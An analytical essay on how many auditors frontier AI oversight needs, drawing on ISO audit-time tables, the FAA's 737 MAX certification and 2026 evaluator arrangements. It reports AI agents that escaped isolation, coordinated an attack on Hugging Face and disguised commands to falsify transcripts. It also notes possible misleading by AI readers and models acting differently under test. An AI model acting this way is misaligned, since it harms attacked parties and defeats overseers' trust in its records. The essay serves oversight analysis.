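Thousands of companies hold certificates for managing quality under the standard ISO 9001 or information security under ISO/IEC 27001. A private certifier audits the company's procedures and issues the certificate, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. Because companies shop around, a certifier can win clients by offering a shorter, cheaper audit. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of accreditation bodies, therefore published IAF MD 5, which includes a table of audit times. ISO/IEC 27006, the standard for certifiers of information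 security, has a similar table.

Both tables start from the number of people who work within the scope of the certificate. The days below are for a company's first audit, and a day is normally eight hours of one auditor's time.

| People | Quality (ISO 9001) | Information security (ISO/IEC 27001) |
|---|---|---|
| 26–45 | 4 days | 8.5 days |
| 86–125 | 7 days | 12 days |
| 176–275 | 9 days | 14 days |
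| 876–1,175 | 13 days | 18.5 days |
| 1,551–2,025 | 15 days | 21 days |

The number of audit days rises much more slowly than the number of people. A security audit of a company with 2,000 people is only 50% longer than one of a company with 200. This is reasonable when many people follow the same procedures, since an auditor can check a sample. IAF MD 5 also lets a certifier count people who do repetitive jobs, such as cleaners or call-centre staff, as fewer than their actual number.

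The certifier then adjusts the figure for complexity. ISO/IEC 27006 includes a scoring method with six factors, each marked from 1 to 3. Three concern the business: how critical its sector is, how complicated its processes are, and how new its management system is. The other three concern its technology: the variety of its computer systems, its dependence on suppliers and cloud services, and how much software it develops. In each group, a total of 3 or 4 counts as low complexity, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as high.

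Take a company of 200 people that writes payroll software for hospitals. Its customers work in a critical sector (2), its processes are standard but varied (2), and it has some parts of a management system in place (2). The total is 6, so its business complexity is medium. It uses several kinds of computer system (2), relies heavily on cloud services (3) and develops a lot of its own software (3), which makes 8, or high. For this combination, the method adds between 10% and 50% to the table's 14 days, giving a range of 15.4 to 21 days. If the certifier chose 30%, the audit would take:

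14 days × 1.3 = 18.2 days

Two auditors would need about nine working days each. In each of the next two years, the certifier would do a shorter check that takes about a third of the initial time, or roughly six auditor-days.

A company of 200 people with low scores in both groups could have its audit cut by 30%, the maximum reduction, to 9.8 days, while one with high scores could need up to twice the standard time, or 28 days. The certifier assigns the scores, but the client pays the certifier and usually prefers a cheaper audit. An accreditation body can easily check the arithmetic, but it is harder to prove that a company given a 2 for complexity should have received a 3.

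IAF MD 5 forbids certifiers from planning longer working days to reduce the number of audit days. But the table doesn't measure what auditors do with their time, and two weeks from an auditor who has never seen a cloud system count the same as two weeks from an expert. ISO/IEC 27006 covers competence separately, mostly in words rather than numbers.

Headcount is also a poor measure of how hard some systems are to audit. A 200-person company that trains a large AI model starts from the same 14 days as a 200-person company that resells office software. The scoring method would lengthen the AI company's audit, but would at most double it. And if a company replaces employees with AI agents, its standard audit gets shorter, even though the agents' work may need more checking than the employees' did. ISO/IEC 42006, a newer standard for certifiers of AI management systems, belongs to the same family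 of standards.

### Aircraft: a few dozen people overseeing 1,500

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe. It lets employees of large manufacturers do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA oversees these employees, a little like a lead auditor relying on specialists whom the auditee employs.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

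According to official reviews of the 737 MAX certification, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, not all of them engineers. Boeing's delegated organisation had around 1,500 people, more than 30 for each employee in the FAA office, which also oversaw Boeing's other aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that too few FAA specialists had worked on the 737 MAX.

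The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on, at first 28 of the project's 87 certification plans and eventually 79 of 91, according to a 2020 timeline from the Transportation Department's inspector general. Delegating routine work is supposed to leave the regulator with time for new and risky features. But during development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, and key FAA engineers didn't know. The Joint Authorities panel thought extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks of it were adequate.

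The FAA was short of experience as well as staff. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that when an experienced FAA engineer left, responsibility for the aircraft's flight controls passed to two colleagues with little background in the subject. Boeing's delegated engineers generally knew the aircraft much better than the people overseeing them. This gap can widen over time. A regulator that delegates most of its technical work may lose the skill to supervise it, because engineers who only review summaries of other people's tests get little practice in doing the tests.

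The delegated engineers were many and experienced, but they weren't independent. The House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) describes an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the delegated employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. It also describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. Those specialists had found the problem, so the failure was in what DeAngelo would call reporting.

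The inspector general warned in 2015 that the FAA lacked an effective method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee delegated organisations. No rule tied the size of its Boeing office to the number of Boeing's delegates. If the law had required one FAA employee for every ten delegates, the office would have needed 150 people, over three times as many as it had, and someone might have had time to ask what had changed in MCAS. But the FAA could have met the ratio by hiring recent graduates, or by asking Boeing to appoint fewer delegates, which would have left fewer people checking the aircraft.

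Boeing also withheld information, so more staff might not have helped. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA group they deceived decided what pilot training and manuals should cover. An experienced engineer with access to the test data would have been harder to mislead, but a headcount rule would not guarantee that access.

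In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each employee to whom a large manufacturer gives delegated powers, assign its own advisers to those employees, and review certain critical features before delegating work on those features. Congress also authorised money for more technical specialists, but set no ratio of overseers to delegates.

### Which numbers have lasted

The EU dropped its minimum firm size after 15 years, while the experience rule and the audit-time tables remain in force. Auditors of any size can meet both remaining rules, so small auditors don't need exceptions. The tables are the most durable, having survived several revisions over more than two decades. They scale with the client and let the certifier adjust for difficulty, so they usually still work for new kinds of clients. They may also have lasted because they suit certifiers, who would otherwise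 have to compete by offering ever shorter audits.

These minimums have lasted, but that doesn't prove they work. There is no good evidence that certifiers who follow the tables find more faults, and the MDR's experience rule has applied only since 2021. The Commission kept that rule in its reform proposal after a severe shortage, which shows that officials still think it worthwhile, but they reached that view without measuring its effect.

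The minimum fleet size did not measure whether a society surveyed ships well or understood a particular type of ship. Years of experience are a better measure, but they don't show how much a person learned, and the rule did not account for how many such people Europe had. The audit-time tables ensure that someone spends the required days on an audit, but not that they have the skill to use that time well. Requiring both a minimum time and relevant experience for the people who work those hours would cover more than either rule alone. Even that would not have been enough for MCAS unless the engineers had also seen the changed design and their managers had backed them when they objected.

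## How much work does it take to audit a frontier AI system?

Under the audit-time tables for information security, the first audit of a 200-person AI developer takes at most 28 auditor-days. A frontier AI audit covers information security too, but the auditor must also find out what the developer's models can do, how they behave, and whether managers would act on a warning. The tables allow little time for that. Researchers roughly estimated the work in 2024, and evaluators who have since worked inside the companies have published some details of the effort.

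### The parts of an audit

Stein and colleagues divide AI audits by subject into governance, security and the model itself. For each subject, somebody has to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it.

In a governance audit, compliance auditors read documents and interview staff to learn who approves a release, how the company ranks its risks and what it would do in an emergency. Someone who has audited banks or hospitals could probably do most of this. Stein and colleagues treat training data as part of governance but estimate its staffing separately. The auditor checks where the data came from, whether the developer had the right to use it and whether it is biased, which requires a data analyst and perhaps a copyright lawyer. In a security audit, specialists look for weaknesses in the developer's systems, try to break in and test how staff respond to an attack.

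Model testing needs the widest range of specialists. Machine-learning engineers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Red-teamers, including biologists and chemists, spend a long time trying to get the model to give dangerous help. Other engineers build software around the model that lets it work through long tasks alone, then test what it can do and what it tends to do. Social scientists study how people use the model and how it affects society.

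Some of these tests need only black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs, as any customer can. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings as well, and grey-box access is somewhere in between.

Judging the evidence takes different skills from collecting it. Suppose a model gives only a partial answer when asked how to make a virus more contagious. It may not have learned the rest, its training may have taught it to withhold the rest, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. A virologist can judge whether the partial answer would have helped anyone, and an engineer can judge whether more effort might have drawn out a better one. Someone then has to combine the two opinions into a conclusion the auditor is willing to sign.

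Brundage and colleagues want an audit to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They argue that an auditor who tests only one component can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, a model might pass every test while an untested version has access to the company's servers.

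### Four levels of assurance

The amount of work an audit takes depends on how confident its readers need to be in the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of one system. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.

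Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor sees more non-public information than at AAL-1, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organisationally feasible yet.

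Each level takes more work than the one below because the auditor has to check something it could previously assume. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches nearly every attempt by its AI agents to get around a safeguard. At AAL-1, a few people might read the company's description and try some attacks on a test system. At AAL-2, they would also read real logs, interview the staff who handle alerts and check how managers responded to those alerts.

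At AAL-3, the auditor might no longer assume the logs are complete, and would have to trace them back to the machines that produced them. At AAL-4, it would also have to rule out that the company was running an unmonitored copy of the model elsewhere. That could mean accounting for all of the company's computing hardware, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Deeper access also makes an audit harder to staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show its most sensitive information only to some members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Those members can't pass the work to colleagues who lack access, and if one falls ill, a replacement may need the company's approval.

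### An estimate from regulators' staff numbers

Stein and colleagues made two estimates of the staff needed, using data from the first half of 2024. For the first, they calculated how many government employees do audit work per unit of revenue in other industries and applied that ratio to AI.

The calculation for aviation shows how many assumptions this took. The FAA had 5,140 people in its flight standards service. The researchers assigned a third of them to certification, inspection and related work, then removed a fifth of that third for enforcement, which left about 1,370. They added two-sixths of the 1,354 people in aircraft certification, because two of that office's six tasks looked like auditing. The total came to 1,822 people. They estimated the revenue of the US commercial aircraft industry at $63 billion, so:

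1,822 ÷ 63 = 28.9 staff per billion dollars

They put the US generative AI industry at $25 billion, which gives about 720 staff. At $50 billion, the same ratio gives about 1,450. The choice of industry matters even more:

| Industry | Government audit staff per $1 billion | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 66.7 | 1,670 |
| Aviation | 28.9 | 720 |
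| Cybersecurity of power grids | 13.6 | 340 |
| Medical devices | 6.5 | 160 |
| Credit ratings | 0.2 | 5 |
| Accounting | About 0 | 0 |

Stein and colleagues chose the industries at the top of the table as the best models for AI if AI's risks proved severe, and concluded that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public staff. They called the figures a first, simplistic estimate and acknowledged that an industry's size may not correspond to its demand for audits.

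Revenue seems a poor guide to how much audit work is needed, though it is a better guide to what the industry can afford to pay for audits. If a developer doubles the number of customers for the same model, its revenue may double, but there is still only one model to test. A model that a developer uses only for its own research earns nothing directly, but it may be the developer's most dangerous model.

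The ratios also depend on whom the researchers counted. The ratio for accounting is almost zero because they included only two SEC employees, who handle the PCAOB's board appointments and budget, and left out the PCAOB's own inspectors and everyone at the audit firms. The aviation ratio leaves out manufacturers' employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf, such as the about 1,500 at Boeing. A ratio also reproduces any staff shortage in the industry it comes from. The FAA had too few specialists on the 737 MAX, so an AI regulator staffed at the FAA's ratio might also be too small.

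### An estimate from the tasks

For their second estimate, Stein and colleagues asked experts how many people each task would take for one new model or major update. Eleven replied: three from AI developers, three from regulators' audit teams, two from universities and three from non-profits that audit AI. The estimates are 80% intervals, so the true figure should fall inside the range four times out of five. The experts gave one set of estimates for practice in early 2024 and another for what auditors would need in one to three years if the risks were high.

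The table shows the model-testing tasks in the high-risk future, counting a week as a quarter of a month.

| Task | People and time | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting how the developer trained and tested the model | 1–2 for a month | 1–2 |
| Automated benchmarks | 1–3 for a week | 0.25–0.75 |
| Benchmarks that people run by hand | 2–5 for a week | 0.5–1.25 |
| Red-teaming by experts | 10–100 for a month | 10–100 |
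| Drawing out abilities and tendencies with extra software | 10–100 for a month | 10–100 |
| Studies of how people interact with the model | 10–100 for a month | 10–100 |
| Studies of wider social impact | 10–100 for a month | 10–100 |
| Judging the evidence | 3–20 for a month | 3–20 |
| Managing the project | 2–5 for a month | 2–5 |
| Total | | 47–429 |

Suppose six developers each have four major releases a year, making 24 audits. At the low end of 46.75 person-months per audit, the work comes to 1,122 person-months, or about 94 people working full time for a year. At the high end of 429 person-months per audit, it comes to 10,296 person-months, or 858 people. Stein and colleagues did not calculate these totals, which are derived from the figures in their table.

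The calculation overstates the range, because the true figures are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their intervals. Each interval leaves about one chance in ten that the real number is higher, so if the four largest tasks were independent, the chance that all of them would exceed their upper bounds would be one in 10,000. Assuming independence and a skewed (lognormal) distribution, those four tasks together would probably take about 90 to 320 person-months instead of 40 to 400, and the full-time staff needed would be roughly 190 to 700. But the tasks aren't independent. If a new kind of risk slows red-teaming, it will probably slow the other tests too, so the true range lies somewhere between the two calculations.

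A more serious weakness is that those four tasks make up most of the total and all have the same range, 10 to 100. The shared range looks more like a guess at the order of magnitude than a measurement. Elsewhere the paper assumes that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. On that basis, 100 people could cover eight threats at once, which is plausible for a very thorough audit but a lot for a small update.

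The same method gives 1 to 10 person-months for governance, 3 to 10 for data and 4 to 9 for security. Model testing therefore accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the work. Governance's real share is probably smaller than this estimate, because an auditor would not need to repeat all of the governance work for every release. A firm with plenty of compliance and security staff could still be unable to do most of the audit.

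The aviation figure of 720 falls within the range from the task list, but this is weak confirmation. The range is wide, and one method counts government staff while the other counts everyone who does the work.

### What evaluators did in 2026

Several of the most detailed records of actual audit work come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its lightest reviews check a company's written argument. In March 2026 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine Anthropic's work. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy of the report and other material. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another risk report, the reviewers had answers to more than two dozen questions and some non-public evidence.

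Other work involved testing the models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a one-month window for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included access to the models' raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do. METR also lists an exercise at OpenAI that took two people three weeks, or 1.5 person-months.

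The best-documented case followed an incident in July 2026, when some of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 person-days in total. They also had to write a report, which was 91 pages long according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

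OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI did not intend to sell that model, which was built for research, so a staffing formula based on revenue would have given it no weight.

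Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many contained several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. By Stein and colleagues' figures, that amount would pay a machine-learning engineer for more than two years. Headcount alone is therefore a poor measure of the cost of such an investigation.

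The AI readers also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that they had misled the investigators on purpose.

Extra days on site improved the work. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. With only the original two days, that mistake might have reached the published report.

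Even so, the investigation was narrow. The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. An auditor assessing whether OpenAI was managing its risks properly would have had to examine all three.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, took much longer but addressed only the narrower question of whether AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, as well as results from unreleased models. A team of three working full time for those eleven weeks would have spent about 8 person-months, and a team of six about 16.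 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that preparations had started earlier in the year.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other companies speed up. METR saw much more than a customer could, but readers still have to take much of its conclusion on trust.

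Anthropic has also made a more permanent arrangement, giving six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement. If all six work there full time, they will provide 72 person-months a year, or 18 for each of four releases. That is well below the 47 in the low estimate, and they also have to examine incidents and company practices.

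The amount of work recorded looks closer to what experts described for 2024 than to what they forecast for a high-risk future. In 2024, Stein and colleagues' experts thought that judging the evidence from model tests took fewer than two people working for a month, and that studying how people interact with a model took fewer than five people. Those figures would still fit much of METR's work two years later.

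The small teams of 2026 don't show that the larger estimates were wrong. METR's hours are only part of the outside effort, since other evaluators test the same models, and an incident investigation is not a full audit before release. At OpenAI, three people with plenty of computing power still had to leave many important questions unexamined and rely on analysis they could not fully check.

### Why AI is harder to staff for than accounts

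A financial auditor usually gives an opinion once a year, on a period that has ended. Frontier developers release models several times a year and change them in between. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore recommend periodic deep audits of matters that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. METR finished collecting evidence for its four-company report on 16 March and published it on 19 May, when some findings may already have been out of date.

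Frequent releases also make the workload uneven. The 94 full-time staff in the low estimate could handle two releases a month. If three developers released models in the same month, their auditors would need about 140 people, some of whom would have little to do the next month. Accounting firms also have a busy season, but they know when it will come, whereas an AI developer can bring a release forward at short notice in response to a competitor's launch.

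The methods are also less settled. No test of whether a model could do an AI researcher's work is as dependable as writing to a bank to confirm a balance. In the automated research report that METR reviewed, Anthropic's tests had become too easy for its models, so its argument relied on a survey of 16 employees. For the November assessment, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

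When auditors have to invent a test, they can't say in advance how long it will take. Stein and colleagues' experts found time especially hard to predict for new methods and high-risk subjects. Firms also can't hire people with years of practice in some of the tests, because those tests are only months old. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the eleven weeks, as it received more detailed information. A team that had stopped after three weeks might have reached a different conclusion and been just as confident in it.

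A model may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Managers sometimes tidy up their records before a financial audit, but the accounts can't react to the auditor. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised the command it was running at least once. These disguises were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out better forgeries. An auditor therefore has to check whether the records are genuine before relying on them, which adds work at every level of assurance.

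Even an honest set of tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. An auditor that runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Computers can run that many, but somebody still has to recognise a bad result. The attack on Hugging Face depended on many agents running at the same time and finding one another, so an auditor that tested agents one at a time could have missed it no matter how many tasks it ran.

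## Who is able to audit frontier AI today?

As of December 2026, the people who can test frontier AI work for small research groups, start-ups, consulting firms and government institutes. Some of these organisations don't regard themselves as auditors. METR said nobody should consider its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude to be audits.

Demand for evaluators' work rose sharply after the attack on Hugging Face. CNBC (2026) wrote in October that evaluators had been in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the AI industry two months earlier. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

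### Small groups that specialise in AI

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC. It lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff, so the team that can run tests is much smaller than the total headcount.

METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. It announced commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. Donors may pay such commitments over several years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but METR can clearly afford to hire. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), between March and June it recruited from top PhD programmes, gave some contractors full-time jobs and hired an experienced chief operating officer.

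Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office fund METR. It refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. OpenAI's researchers each use around $600 of AI tokens a day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. At that rate, METR's 25 technical staff would use about $3.75 million worth in 250 working days. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

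Apollo Research, based in London, studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developer's intentions. In January it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It now sells software for monitoring AI agents. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026), it reported having three people in a new San Francisco office and hoped to have at least ten by the end of the year. It also ranked evaluations as its second priority, behind research on how scheming arises, so its total headcount would overstate how many people it can spare for audits.

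Transluce is a non-profit research lab that tests AI models and examines the quality of other people's tests. SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests what models know about dangerous biology. Vals AI is a for-profit start-up that builds benchmarks for particular industries. CNBC reported that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its growth shows that a commercial evaluator can expand quickly, but testing whether a model can do a lawyer's or an accountant's job is quite different from auditing a developer's safety claims.

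Established commercial evaluators can also lose their independence. In early 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a data company with its own research lab, as its first outside evaluator. Scale AI argued in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that the arrangement would spare governments the cost of building their own testing operation. A few months later Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale AI.

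### Security testers, consultants and governments

Security is the easiest part of an audit to staff from outside AI, because many firms already test company networks. Testing AI agents that can hack is newer and less settled. ITPro attributed incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" at Irregular, a firm that specialises in testing AI security. An auditor that runs dangerous tests therefore needs staff who can both design and contain them.

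METR also needs people to protect what it learns. It reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but it has fewer than 50 people and has to defend secrets that well-funded attackers would want.

Consulting firms have far more staff. Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy Faculty, a British AI company with over 400 specialists, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Faculty had done safety work for OpenAI and Anthropic. But most of its business has been building AI systems for companies and public bodies, so only some of its specialists are likely to have tested a frontier model for dangerous behaviour.

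Governments have built teams too. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's evaluation team as one of the largest in the world, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its user. The testers first thought nobody could exploit the weaknesses, but they then combined them with a trick that misleads the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

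That example is a good argument for mixed teams, since an ordinary security tester might have stopped at the first conclusion. Government testers can also bring in experts with security clearances, but they mostly test products and models, and don't sign an opinion on whether a company's claims are true.

| Organisation | Type | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Under 50, with 25 technical staff listed | $71 million in new commitments |
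| Vals AI | Start-up | About 30, up from 8 | $40 million funding round |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Over 400 AI specialists when Accenture agreed to buy it | At least $2 billion expected over five years from Accenture and Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Public funds |

### Is that enough people?

Fifty people working only on audits would supply 600 person-months a year. By the task estimates from Stein and colleagues, that is enough for about 13 major releases at the low estimate of work per release, but only one or two at the high estimate. METR's 25 technical staff could cover about six releases at the low estimate if they gave up all their research, but that would be unwise because the research produces the tests used in audits.

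The whole field has several hundred specialists, who could probably fill the 94 full-time positions that the low estimate requires for 24 releases a year. They could not fill the 858 in the high estimate, even with Faculty's staff, unless companies and governments lent many more people.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was. Apollo Research's undated advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, offers a salary of £100,000 to £200,000 (roughly $135,000 to $270,000). At the top of that range, salaries would total about $25 million a year for 94 people and about $232 million for 858. METR's new commitments alone would cover the smaller group's salaries for nearly three years.

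*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It estimates the contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company. Six companies would therefore raise $60 million to $300 million, which would easily cover the smaller group's salaries and, at best, the larger group's too. The fund would also prevent a company from rewarding a lenient assessor with more work, but it would not supply people with rare combinations of expertise, such as virologists who know how to test language models.

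The time developers allow is a separate constraint. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR also quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, who says outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

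Short deadlines greatly increase the number of people an auditor needs at once. At 21 working days a month, the low estimate of 47 person-months comes to about 980 person-days. Finishing in 20 business days would take about 49 people, and finishing in four would take about 245. Some of the work could happen earlier or later, and no group of 245 people could coordinate in four days. In practice evaluators test less, as SecureBio did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a non-profit, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, and hiring more evaluators would not change that.

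### Borrowing skills from other organisations

An auditor that lacks some skills can hire subcontractors, or several organisations can form a consortium and share the work, but someone still has to be responsible for the whole audit. When accounting firms share an audit of a US-listed company, the lead firm must do enough of the work itself to justify that role. It supervises the other firms, although in some cases it may instead tell readers that another firm is responsible for a stated part.

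Without a lead auditor, two competent teams can miss a serious problem. Suppose a biology team finds that a model gives dangerous help only when its safeguards are off, and concludes that the risk is acceptable while they stay on. A security team finds that some business customers can switch the safeguards off, but calls this a minor fault because it doesn't know what the model would then reveal. Each team has done its job, but neither has warned anyone that a customer could get help with a biological weapon. A lead auditor has to understand both findings well enough to recognize the risk they create together.

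Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture relies heavily on borrowed expertise. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Accenture evaluators led by Faculty would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will test models and safeguards, and assess whether models behave as intended. Apollo Research has said that evaluators want to work inside developers because testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

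Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building this capacity. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also said that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. These admissions are sensible, but they don't specify what Accenture would be responsible for if it missed something.

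Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell AI systems to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation work addressed the possible conflict of interest. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier AI companies, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears not to meet this condition because of its joint business group with Anthropic.

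By the measure that regulators use for accounting firms, Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over five years. But the people at Accenture who handle Anthropic may still have a great deal to lose, as their counterparts at Arthur Andersen did. Accenture, which has the most staff of the evaluators with a known headcount, therefore has the most obvious commercial conflict.

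ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will also use other evaluators and that Accenture will also work for other developers. METR pays for its own work at Anthropic. Several evaluators inside one company can check one another, but neither Accenture nor METR acts as the other's lead auditor.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

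OpenAI divided the work more finely. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with four organisations, and the AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
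- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's team will provide 24 person-months, about half the low estimate for testing a single release, and will spend it all on one kind of risk. That is probably a better use of six people than a shallow review of everything. But as thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. No lead auditor is responsible for noticing that gap, and readers who see four respected names might assume that someone has covered it.

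Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the agreements fall well short of that. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and no assessor can read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessment team. A skilled auditor is of little use if the company being audited can reject them.

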